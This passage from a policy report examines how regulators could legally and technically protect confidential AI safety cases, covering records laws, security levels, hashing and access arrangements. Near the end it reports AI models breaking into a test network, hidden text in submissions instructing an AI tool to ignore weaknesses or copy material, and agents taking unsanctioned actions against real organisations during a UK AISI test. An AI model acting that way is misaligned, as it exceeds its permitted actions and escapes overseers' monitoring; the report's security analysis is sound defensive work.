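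Congress also added a foreseeable-harm test in 2016. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York applied this test to the journalist Charles Seife's request for FDA records on a muscular dystrophy drug. The court required harm to the manufacturer's commercial or financial interests, and found that the FDA had shown it. The 2016 test therefore partly restores the harm test that the Supreme Court removed from Exemption 4. Heron's developer should explain the likely harm, passage by passage, when it submits the file. But a journalist who requested the file could not defeat Exemption 4 by showing that the public urgently needed to know about Heron's weaknesses.

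Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. The 2009 executive order on classification requires an official to identify damage that disclosure could do to national security, and it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A method of getting past Heron's biology filter might qualify once the department held it, but the model's training cost probably would not. Judges seldom overrule a classification decision, so the protection is strong. But every reader needs a clearance, and the developer's foreign engineers might not be allowed to read the reviewers' questions about a filter they had built.

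Exemption 3 would suit safety cases better. It lets Congress keep a type of record secret through another statute, without any test of commercial value. But the statute has to fit the records closely. In the food-stamp case, the Agriculture Department first relied on a law protecting certain data about the programme, and an appeals court found that the law did not cover the shops' takings. Since 2009, any new statute of this kind must also cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3.

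If officials decide to release part of the file, an executive order from 1987 normally requires them to notify the developer first and let it object. If they reject the objection, the developer can sue. The Supreme Court established the basis for such lawsuits in Chrysler v. Brown (1979), when the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing its workforce records. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. However, a company can ask a court to set aside a release that breaks another law.

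That other law is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is dismissal, plus a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutions are rare, and the Act matters mostly because it comes close to prohibiting the release of information that Exemption 4 only permits agencies to withhold. But it does not generally cover outside contractors or state officials, and a valid regulation can authorise disclosure. Chrysler won on that last point because Congress had not given the Labor Department sufficient authority for its disclosure rules.

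### A request in California

Suppose the journalist instead asks California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) for the summaries of Heron's internal risks. SB 53 automatically exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act, along with critical incident reports and certain reports from employees. Officials therefore do not have to weigh the public interest or show commercial harm. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the legislature's digest of the law, notes that California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any such limit on public access with findings that identify the interest being protected and show why it needs protection. An earlier version of the bill also exempted summaries of independent audits, but lawmakers dropped both the audits and the exemption.

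The exemption covers only the reports that the law names. If a Cal OES analyst emailed the developer with questions about a summary, the developer's reply might need an ordinary exemption to stay confidential. One such exemption, the catch-all, applies only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

SB 53's need-to-know duty is narrower still, because the section reproduced by Counsel Stack does not apply it to incident reports. Yet a report on how someone stole a model's weights could be more useful to an attacker than a summary stating that internal risks are low. The section also sets no penalty for an official who leaks either kind of document. Californian courts have allowed lawsuits to stop the release of confidential records since 2012, but the developer would have to learn of the planned release in time to sue.

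### A request in the United Kingdom

A request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 for a file held by UK AISI would go to the science department, which runs the institute. Three sections of the Act are likely to matter.

Section 43 protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Section 24 protects information when secrecy is necessary to safeguard national security. Under both sections, the department must release the material unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A minister can certify that national security requires the exemption, and a tribunal can review the certificate, but the department must still weigh the public interest. If the journalist argued that millions of people used Heron without knowing that its filters failed, the department would have to take the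 argument seriously.

Section 41 gives the developer more certainty. It covers information that the department obtained from someone else and could not disclose without committing an actionable breach of confidence. Under English law, the information must be confidential in nature, and the recipient must have accepted, or had reason to recognise, a duty to protect it. Section 41 is an absolute exemption, so the Act's usual public-interest test does not apply. But a court would not enforce a duty of confidence if disclosure was justified in the public interest, so officials still have to consider that defence. Unlike under the usual test, they start by presuming in favour of secrecy.

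The institute's own test results are harder to protect because it did not obtain them from the developer. To withhold them, it would have to rely on sections 24 and 43. Parliament could close this gap by passing a law that prohibits disclosure, since section 44 of the Act automatically exempts anything that another law forbids officials to release. Parliament already does this for information that competition regulators collect about companies.

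If the department decided to release the file, the developer could not appeal to the Information Commissioner, who hears complaints from people who request information. The developer would have to ask a court to intervene. Official guidance encourages departments to consult companies before releasing information, but a statutory notice period would be safer.

Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official or government contractor can go to prison for up to two years for leaking certain information about security, defence, international relations or crime. The crime category includes information likely to lead to an offence if disclosed, which might cover a working bypass for Heron's filters. The Act would not normally cover Heron's training cost. The National Security Act 2023 fills some of this gap. It punishes stealing or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power with up to 14 years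 in prison, but it would not apply to an employee who sold the file to a British competitor.

### A request in the European Union

The AI Office in Brussels would hold Heron's Model Report. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, this includes source code, with exceptions taken from the EU's trade-secrets directive, which allows some disclosures for journalism and to expose wrongdoing. The duty also covers information that authorities need to keep secret for inspections, investigations and audits, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 78*. It can therefore protect the regulator's plans too.

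Article 78 does not settle the journalist's request, because a 2001 regulation also gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to the Commission's documents. EU courts try to apply such laws together so that neither cancels the other. Under the 2001 regulation, the Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine public security or personal privacy. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The security exception might cover Heron's biology transcripts, while most of its commercial secrets would be subject to the public-interest test.

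The Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that whole categories of files, such as merger files, are confidential. In 2020, it refused to require such a presumption for drug-trial reports, after PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing one. The company had to explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. Model Reports resemble merger files because the AI Office uses them to investigate companies, and they resemble drug-trial reports because they contain evidence about a product's safety. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that a court will treat every page of its report as confidential.

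A post on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2025) argues that Article 78 already favours companies, because they can often obstruct access with a bare claim of secrecy, while regulators must meet a standard of strict necessity. The Act applies that standard to what authorities may request, which could give Heron's developer an excuse to refuse its alert records. But the complaint about bare claims is hard to reconcile with the drug-trial ruling, at least for documents the regulator already holds.

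| | No separate public-interest test | Officials or a court must weigh the public interest |
|---|---|---|
| **US federal** | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, though officials must usually foresee harm under 1 and 4 | Exemptions for personal privacy |
| **California** | Reports named in SB 53 | Other records under the catch-all exemption |
| **United Kingdom** | Section 44, if Parliament passes a specific prohibition; section 41, apart from the defence to breach of confidence | Sections 24 and 43 |
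| **European Union** | Public security and personal privacy | Commercial interests and investigations |

### Other ways to reach the file

Suppose a criminal uses Heron to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers could seek the safety case through discovery, the procedure by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other and from outsiders. FOIA exemptions do not determine what they can get. An American judge would consider how relevant the safety case is and what harm its disclosure could do, and might let only the hospital's lawyers and experts read it. Even then, people the receiving body had never vetted would have the file. The hospital could also demand the developer's own copy, so a statute that protected only the government's copy would achieve little in this case. Prosecutors can subpoena documents too, and other regulators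 often have similar powers.

Legislators are harder to restrict. FOIA's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena it. Members of Congress also have constitutional immunity for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee hearing to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The British Parliament has similar powers. In 2018 a House of Commons committee made a businessman visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, then published many of them. A receiving body can ask a committee to read Heron's file in a secure room, but it cannot be certain that every member will keep its contents confidential.

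Sharing between agencies is more routine, so it is probably a more common risk. The same section of SB 53 requires Cal OES to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety when it passes an incident report to another state body or the federal government, but does not require the recipient to promise confidentiality. A copy held by a federal agency would fall under FOIA, not California's automatic exemption, and a federal official would have to assess separately whether Exemption 4 applies. The section does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents that officials may share, so the authority to share them is less clear.

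EU law protects a document more reliably after it is shared. *Article 75, EU AI Act* requires the AI Office to send relevant information within 30 days to a national authority that needs it to investigate a high-risk AI system, and *Article 78* requires that authority to protect it. Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

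Submitting a document can also forfeit legal privilege, which normally stops opponents in court from demanding communications such as a lawyer's memo to a client. Most American federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one government agency loses the privilege against everyone else. If Heron's developer voluntarily submitted its lawyers' memo on whether an incident broke the law, the hospital could then demand it. Anthropic's policy is to withhold passages from external reviewers when sharing them would endanger its legal right to confidentiality. That seems reasonable given this risk, though it could leave a reviewer without the frankest account of an incident.

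Under a law Congress passed in 2006, a bank that gives a privileged document to its federal regulator does not lose the privilege against other people. The same rule for safety cases would not deprive litigants of documents they could otherwise obtain, because without it developers would keep those documents to themselves. English courts already let a company share a privileged document for a limited purpose without losing the privilege, so Britain has less need for a new rule.

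### When publication takes property

A government might want to publish part of a safety case years after promising to keep it secret. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court considered when such a disclosure is a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on the safety of its pesticides because it could not sell them without registering them. The agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use some to assess competitors' products.

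The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government had taken that property depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each study. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute let companies designate trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Disclosing those secrets, or using them for a competitor, in breach of that guarantee could therefore be a taking. Before 1972 the statute gave no such guarantee, and the Trade Secrets Act alone did not create one. After 1978 the statute set out how the agency would use and disclose companies' data, so a company that still applied had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its product.

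A statute on safety cases could therefore state from the start which parts will become public and when. For example, it might require the body to publish the description of a filter bypass 90 days after the repair. If Congress promised permanent secrecy and later allowed disclosure, it could owe the developer money, and the secret would be hard to value once publication had made it worthless. Compensation would also not make the secret confidential again. Monsanto could seek payment, but the Court did not let it block the disclosures on constitutional grounds as long as payment was available.

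The bargain might be less secure for AI than for pesticides. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Court rejected the idea that permission to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is a special benefit that government can trade for property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would describe Heron as ordinary software, and the government would point to its skill in biology. A licensing law that explained why frontier models are hazardous would give the government the better argument, though the courts might still disagree.

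### Whether officials may use a submission against the developer

Even when a file is kept from outsiders, the officials who read it can still use it against the developer. Some people want a use limit, like the one in the American infrastructure scheme, that would stop officials from bringing enforcement cases based on what a company has disclosed. They expect developers to be more candid if an admission cannot lead to a fine.

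Suppose Heron's safety case admits that for two months nobody checked misuse alerts at weekends. A complete ban on using such admissions would probably make them more common. But it would also prevent the body from citing the gap when ordering the developer to hire weekend staff. A cynical developer could even confess to everything it expected investigators to find, so that none of it could be used against the developer.

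A ban that covered only the document would be less drastic, because officials could still obtain and use the shift records. But lawyers would then argue over whether the officials would have looked for the records without the admission. If the ban also covered evidence found through the submission, the case could depend on the answer. American prosecutors had this problem with Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, who testified to Congress under a promise that nobody would use his testimony against him. An appeals court threw out his convictions in 1990 because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A body with a few dozen staff, most of whom had read Heron's file, would find it very hard to prove that the file hadn't influenced an investigation.

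The US Constitution does not require a ban on using a company's submissions against it. The privilege against self-incrimination protects people, and a corporation cannot use it to withhold its records. Legislators can therefore choose a use limit for practical reasons, mainly to encourage companies to take part in a voluntary scheme. Those reasons are weaker when submission is compulsory, because a licensing body can refuse approval when an answer is evasive.

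Limiting penalties makes more sense than limiting how submissions can be used. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, would never punish a truthful disclosure alone. The hard cases would concern the conduct revealed by an admission like the one about weekend alerts. If managers knew about the gap and told customers that staff checked alerts every day, the deception should remain punishable even though the safety case revealed it. Otherwise the developer could escape punishment by disclosing the offence. If the gap was an honest mistake that the developer had already repaired, a fine would do little except discourage other developers from disclosing theirs.

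Private lawsuits need a separate rule. After a transport accident, federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can use much of the factual material behind those reports. Under a similar rule, the hospital could obtain Heron's alert logs and question the staff, but couldn't obtain the developer's frank list of doubts. The hospital would lose some useful evidence, but the developer would have less reason to leave that list out of the safety case. This trade-off seems acceptable if the law also requires the developer to keep the underlying records.

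### Confidentiality in the pending US bills

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains some of these protections. Within 180 days of enactment, the new Under Secretary would have to set rules for submitting assessment reports securely and protecting the trade secrets in them. Incident and catastrophic-risk reports would go only to staff with a specific need to know, which is a broader duty than the one in SB 53.

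Before publishing their reports, developers could remove trade secrets and any details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They could also remove their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which would include Heron's filters even if the filters were not trade secrets. They would have to explain each type of cut. The Under Secretary could examine the full text of assessments by private verification organisations and decide whether a cut was too broad, usually at the request of the US attorney general or a state attorney general. Members of the public could not request a review.

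The bill's FOIA exemption covers private evaluators' assessments of very large developers and the supporting materials. It does not cover incident reports, the regular summaries of internal risks, or the full versions of documents that developers publish with redactions, which all come under a different section of the bill. If the journalist requested those, the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4 and meet the foreseeable-harm test. Since 2009, Congress has also required new exemptions to cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, but the bill cites only FOIA as a whole. A court might overlook this, because the bill's intention is plain and one Congress cannot bind the next, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a few characters to the citation.

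State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports, risk summaries and assessments. The Under Secretary could make rules for sending these securely, but the bill's exemption applies only to the federal records law. Once a state had a copy, access could depend on that state's own records law. Protection for Heron's file might then vary from state to state, and a rival would send its request wherever protection was weakest.

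The bill's reporting and verification sections also don't limit how recipients may use the information. Large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. An incident report could show that Heron's developer had broken its framework, and the state attorneys general who received the report could sue over it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the reports force, but it would also lead a developer's lawyers to check every sentence for legal risk.

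The bill restricts auditors' access more carefully than the government's. A large developer could require the auditor checking its compliance with its framework to read files on the developer's premises, without copying them or taking notes. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted version of the audit report, but another requires the developer to send the full version of anything it publishes in redacted form. Officials and developers would probably disagree about which clause applied.

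Industry groups objected to an earlier draft on these grounds. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, as saying that the draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The July text addresses part of this concern, but its arrangements for the states make another part worse.

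Less information is available on how the other two bills would handle confidentiality. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would bring incident reporting, more transparency and due process, but doesn't mention how government would protect what it received. The bill's sponsors were still asking for advice on the wording in November. Hashim and colleagues compare it with the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act on evaluation, approval and liability, but not on confidentiality. Government evaluators working inside companies under the SAFE AI Act could read some files without taking copies, which would reduce the number of records open to a request, though their notes would still be government records.

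LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July FRONTIER bill as pending in a House committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors who reintroduce one can rewrite these clauses.

### Clauses for a statute

For a US federal body with power over releases, the law would need to cover at least the following:

- **Records requests.** Exempt the entire submission, later correspondence and the reviewers' working notes, citing Exemption 3 by its paragraph. Require a public summary of each decision, so that the exemption does not also hide the body's reasoning.
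- **Copies.** Apply the same protection to every agency, state, contractor and outside expert that receives the material, and override weaker state records laws. Let the body refuse to share a file with a recipient that cannot protect it.
- **Leaks.** Make knowing disclosure a crime for all of these recipients, including those outside the Trade Secrets Act, with exceptions for lawful reports of wrongdoing.
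- **Publication.** List in advance what will become public and when. Give the developer notice of any other planned release and enough time to go to court, except when people need an immediate warning.
- **Lawsuits.** Keep private litigants from obtaining the submission from either the body or the developer, but leave the underlying facts and original records available to them.
- **Privilege.** State that giving a privileged document to the body does not waive the privilege against anyone else.
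- **Enforcement.** Let officials use everything they read to demand repairs or stop a model. Forbid penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, but not for earlier deception or for failing to fix the problem.
- **Congress.** Guarantee the responsible committees access, with a secure place to read the files and a record of who has read them.

A British law could replace the first clause with a prohibition on disclosure that triggers section 44. The EU would probably need to amend the AI Act or its access regulation to give Model Reports a clear presumption of confidentiality, because a promise from the AI Office could not override the public's right to request them.

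## How should submissions be sent, stored and read?

Confidentiality laws restrain officials, journalists and litigants, but a foreign intelligence service will ignore them. The receiving body therefore also has to make its files hard to steal, while letting reviewers read them closely enough to judge the safety cases.

### Who would try to steal a safety case?

Different thieves would want different parts of the file on Heron, the hypothetical model. A foreign intelligence service could exploit the unpatched software flaws, pass the training methods to domestic developers, and identify staff to recruit. Criminals would look for a way past the filters that they could use or sell. A rival developer would care more about costs and methods, and might find it easier to hire a former reviewer than to break into a government office. An insider already has permission to read the file and might leak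 it for money, under threat, out of conviction or by accident.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, make theft easier. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen attackers who have few resources. An agent can also cause damage while working for its owner. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a request for advice on protecting AI systems, lists the actions of deployed agents as a threat, alongside the theft of models and data. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardened test network in every completed run. The models' cyber safeguards were off and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching.

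Many thefts need much less skill. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts how attackers might steal the techniques that improve AI systems. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation.

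The study is about developers' know-how, but safety cases have a similar weakness because their most valuable contents can be very short. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill a terabyte or more, and somebody may notice a thief moving that much data. A list of the known ways past Heron's filters might fit on one page, which a reader could photograph or memorize.

### RAND's five security levels

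In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for AI models, each matched to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes of attacker and worked out what protecting know-how would require at each level. The levels are cumulative, and the last column lists some of the measures that each one adds.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
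|---|---|---|
| **1** | One person with limited skills, several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| **2** | One capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks; sharing by need to know; exit procedures for staff |
| **3** | Ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal sensitivity labels; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring for insider threats |
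| **4** | 100 specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Computers cut off from outside networks; two-person access; shielded rooms |
| **5** | 1,000 experts with state support, several years and up to $1 billion | Cleared staff; no remote work; travel restrictions, perhaps living quarters on site |

Even level 5 does not guarantee security. RAND says a level 4 system can "likely" stop most attacks of the class it is meant to stop, but says only that one could plausibly claim the same for a level 5 system.

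RAND's advice is for developers, and it leaves each organisation to decide which level it needs. Level 4 seems the right minimum for the sensitive parts of stored safety cases. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, and an office with files from nearly every frontier developer would be an obvious target for one of them. Level 3 may be enough for a main text that contains no working attacks, trade secrets or details of safeguards.

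The case for level 5 is weaker. Only a handful of operations reach that scale, and a state prepared to spend $1 billion would probably rather steal Heron's weights than a description of its filters. The developer also keeps its own copy of the safety case, and if that copy is protected at level 3, a thief has little reason to attack the government's copy at level 5. But the government's copy becomes the easier target if the developer reaches level 4 while the government stays at level 3. The body should therefore at least match the best-protected developer that sends it files.

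These levels classify attackers by the people and money they have, so they could quickly go out of date. If an AI model can do the work of several specialists for a few hundred dollars, a criminal gang may be able to attempt attacks that once required a state. The body would need to reassess its level whenever a new generation of models appeared.

Levels 4 and 5 would change how a developer's whole research staff works, and the experts disagreed about whether that was worth it. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. A receiving body could adopt such measures more easily, since it might need only a few rooms for a few dozen readers. It would still have to start early, because some of the facilities and vetting arrangements take years to set up. It would also find little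 ready-made guidance for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in a first version in May, but it covers AI data centres, not offices where people read documents.

### Sending the file

When the UK government requested advice, it asked for Word or PDF files by email and told respondents to leave out classified information and sensitive security details. That is reasonable for a consultation, but Heron's developer would have to include such details, so it needs a safer way to send them.

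One option is an online portal that receives only encrypted files. The body generates two linked keys on a computer that never connects to a network. It keeps the private key there and gives the developer the public key, which can encrypt files but not decrypt them. The developer encrypts the submission before uploading it. Staff then move the encrypted file to the offline computer, decrypt it there and delete the portal's copy. An intruder in the portal would find only files they could not read. CISA, by contrast, kept copies of its encryption keys in the same environment as the data they protected.

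The developer has to be sure that the public key came from the body. If an attacker substituted their own key, the developer would lock Heron's file so that only the attacker could open it. An official could prevent this by handing over the key in person at the first meeting.

Moving files onto the offline computer is also risky, because a document can carry malicious software. Staff could first open each file on a machine that they wipe afterwards, then send the file through a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The UK government's research programme includes controlled links of this kind between systems with different levels of trust, though it aims to adapt them to AI computing. A courier with an encrypted drive may be simpler for the few pages that describe working attacks.

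### Four ways of giving access

The body could receive a full copy of the submission, read it at the developer's offices, log in to a system that the developer runs, or split the submission into a main text and a sensitive annex. Keeping the file in the developer's building is safest for the developer, but it also gives the developer a good deal of control over the review.

A full copy gives reviewers the most freedom. They can search it, compare it with last year's version and reread doubtful passages at any time without the developer knowing which ones worried them. The developer also cannot alter that copy after an accident. But a full copy gives thieves another target, especially if it is stored with every other developer's files. It can also be sought through records requests and subpoenas, which the law has to guard against.

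Having reviewers read the safety case at the developer's offices avoids creating a second copy. But the developer might ban notes, as the July FRONTIER Act would let large developers do with auditors. Reviewers would then have to rely on memory to check whether page 200 of Heron's safety case contradicted page 12. The developer could also see who came, how long they stayed and which folders they opened, and it could close the reading room if its relationship with the body broke down. Reviewers should at least be able to take notes, keep them in the body's own secure store and bring a computer that the developer does not control.

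A system hosted by the developer works like the online data rooms that companies use when negotiating a merger. Officials log in from their own offices, so they can read more often and at less cost. But anyone who steals an official's password may be able to log in too. Hardware security keys and a fixed list of permitted computers would reduce this risk. Reviewers would have less privacy than in a reading room, because the system can record every search. If a reviewer searched for "weekend alerts" five times, the developer could guess the next question and prepare an answer. The developer could also replace a file without telling the reviewers.

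With a split submission, the body keeps the main text on an ordinary secure government system and holds the annex separately. The main text might say that testers found two ways past Heron's biology filter and that the developer has repaired one. The annex would describe both methods. Most reviewers could follow the argument without seeing the dangerous details. Someone who stole the main text would learn that an unrepaired bypass existed, but would still have to find one themselves.

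Splitting a submission works only if developers and officials sort the material carefully. The US federal courts did not, and left many sealed documents in their main system. Developers might also put embarrassing facts in the annex so that fewer people would read them. The body should therefore decide what belongs in the annex and be able to move passages into or out of it.

| | Risk of theft | Reviewers' independence | Permanence of the record |
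|---|---|---|---|
| **Full copy held by government** | Adds a target that may hold many developers' secrets | High; the developer cannot watch them read | High |
| **Reading room at the developer** | No second copy, except for notes and memories | Limited; the developer controls the room | Low, unless the developer must keep the file and the body can check it |
| **System hosted by the developer** | No stored government copy, but a stolen login may open the file | Limited; the developer can record every search | Low, for the same reason |
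| **Split submission** | A thief needs to break into two places to get everything | High if government holds the annex | High for the main text; for the annex, it depends on who keeps it |

The split submission seems the best of the four options for a body that can block a model, with the annex kept on the body's own offline computers during the review. The reviewers can then work without the developer watching, and most of the file does not need level 4 protection. A reading room may still be better for the few items that would stay dangerous for decades, such as detailed biological guidance. The body would then have no copy of those items, so it would need another way to know later what it had read.

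### Proving that a document has not changed

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The body can keep the hash, leave the document with the developer, and check years later whether the developer has altered the document.

Suppose an annex records that Heron's staff missed 12, 40 and 5 misuse alerts on three weekends. A toy version of the method starts with 7. For each number in turn, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the number and keeps only the last three digits.

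- 7 × 31 + 12 = 229
- 229 × 31 + 40 = 7,139, which leaves 139
- 139 × 31 + 5 = 4,314, which leaves 314

The body writes down 314 and leaves the annex with the developer. After an incident, the developer produces an annex with the figures 12, 4 and 5. The same steps give 229, 103 and then 198. Because 198 does not match 314, the body knows this is not the document its reviewer read.

The toy rule is easy to cheat. A developer that wanted to hide the 40 could submit 12, 4 and 121, which also gives 314. A real function such as SHA-256 prevents this because it produces one of 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, usually written as 64 characters, and nobody knows how to control which one. A developer might also search in advance for two versions of the annex, one candid and one harmless, that have the same hash. Under the toy rule, about 40 random versions would give it an even chance of finding a pair. Under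 SHA-256 it would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

In practice, the body and the developer would follow these steps:

1. The developer saves the annex in its final form and adds a long random number to the file.
2. The reviewer reads that file and calculates its hash on a computer that the body controls. If the developer supplied the hash, it could belong to a different document.
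3. Both sides sign a record of the hash, the date and the function they used. The body also gives a copy of this record to an outsider, such as a court or an auditor, so that nobody can later accuse it of swapping the hash.
4. When a dispute arises, the body demands the file and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the document is the one the reviewer read.

The random number protects short or predictable documents. Without it, someone who stole the hash of the three weekend figures could hash every likely combination until one matched. For a long annex, the developer can hash each section separately, so the body can later check one section without asking for the rest.

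A matching hash shows only that the document is unchanged, not that the figure of 40 missed alerts is correct. The body also cannot rebuild a lost document from its hash, so the law would have to require the developer to keep the exact file and would have to treat its loss as seriously as a false statement. Saving the file in a newer format would change the hash, so the developer would need to keep the original alongside any converted copy.

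Hash functions can also fail. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function still in use at the time. The body could record hashes from two unrelated functions, so a forger would have to defeat both.

### Clearances, groups and logs

If the government classified all of Heron's file, every reader would need a security clearance. In the United States, a top-secret clearance often takes many months, and non-citizens generally cannot get one. The higher British clearances usually require five or ten years' residence, although departments can make exceptions. Peter Wallich, formerly UK AISI's senior AI risk manager, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long and restrictive vetting can keep experts who have not lived in Britain long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

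Many AI specialists work outside the country where they grew up, so a body that required clearances for everything would lose some of its best potential reviewers. Clearing a reader might also take longer than Heron stayed on the market. A split submission would reduce both problems. Reviewers who had passed a shorter background check, like the one for nuclear safeguards information, could read the main text, and only those who needed the annex would need a clearance. The body should begin clearing a pool of outside specialists before it needs them. RAND's framework requires cleared staff only at level 5, so a body that aimed for level 4 could decide which parts of the annex justified the delay of a clearance.

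The body would also have to set up need-to-know groups, because a clearance alone should not entitle anyone to read Heron's file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this separation as the main defence for know-how. At level 2, staff informally share material only with teams that need it. At level 3, the organisation names the groups, lists their members and monitors what passes between them. At level 4, each group's files are encrypted separately, so even a spy on the staff could reach only one group's material. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

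The body could have separate groups for Heron's cyber results, biology and the monitoring of customers, but somebody has to judge whether the whole argument holds together. A biologist may accept the filter because they expect the monitoring to catch whatever gets through, while the monitoring specialist assumes that the filter will stop most of it. Only a reader who saw both parts would notice that each reviewer was relying on the other safeguard. The level 5 rule would prevent anyone from seeing both, which is another reason not to adopt level 5 in full. Two or three lead reviewers should be able to read everything about one model, and they should face the strictest vetting and the closest monitoring.

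Access logs should record who opened, printed or copied each document, and when. The body should keep the logs on a separate system, preferably on media that nobody can overwrite, because an administrator who could edit them could hide a theft. Someone outside the review team should check them regularly for unusual access, such as a cyber specialist opening biology files. RAND's level 4 also includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, partly because irregularities can surface when the usual person is away.

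Another level 4 measure is to plant false details that reveal the source of a leak. This would be a bad idea in a safety case, because a reviewer might rely on them. The body could instead vary the spacing or page layout of each copy, which would show whose copy had leaked without misleading anyone. Each copy would then have a different hash, so the body would need to calculate the official hash from the unmarked original. Layout marks would not identify a reviewer who repeated a paragraph from memory.

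### Using AI tools on submissions

Reviewers will want AI help with files that run to hundreds of pages. But pasting Heron's safety case into a commercial chatbot would send it to another company, which may compete with Heron's developer. If they used the developer's own chatbot, the developer could see their questions. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, and the same rule makes sense for assistants that read safety cases.

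A model that runs on the body's own offline computers would avoid this. The body could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but these are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. It could also ask a developer to install a stronger model, but the developer's staff might need to maintain equipment in the same room as their rivals' secrets.

An offline assistant can still leak information within the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may show people material from groups they don't belong to. If one assistant could search every file, a cyber reviewer might ask about Heron's filters and receive a passage from the biology annex. Each group therefore needs its own assistant and search index. The body should not train a shared model on submissions, because the model might later repeat them, and nobody can reliably delete a single document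 from a trained model.

The submission could also mislead the assistant. A file may contain hidden text, whether written by the developer or included by chance in a tester's transcript, that instructs an AI tool to ignore a weakness or copy material elsewhere. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, cautions organisations that test AI agents against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, temporary credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and regular tests of the emergency shutdown. A document assistant needs permission to read one group's files and write a draft, but not access to email or the internet.

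AI can also help protect the store. In July 2026, UK AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. A receiving body could do the same with a copy of its system that contained no real submissions.

### UK AISI's testing incident

Later that month, UK AISI had a serious security failure of its own. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

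UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. It had judged this acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The actions had begun on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for up to three days. The institute had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, so it found the actions only through general network monitoring.

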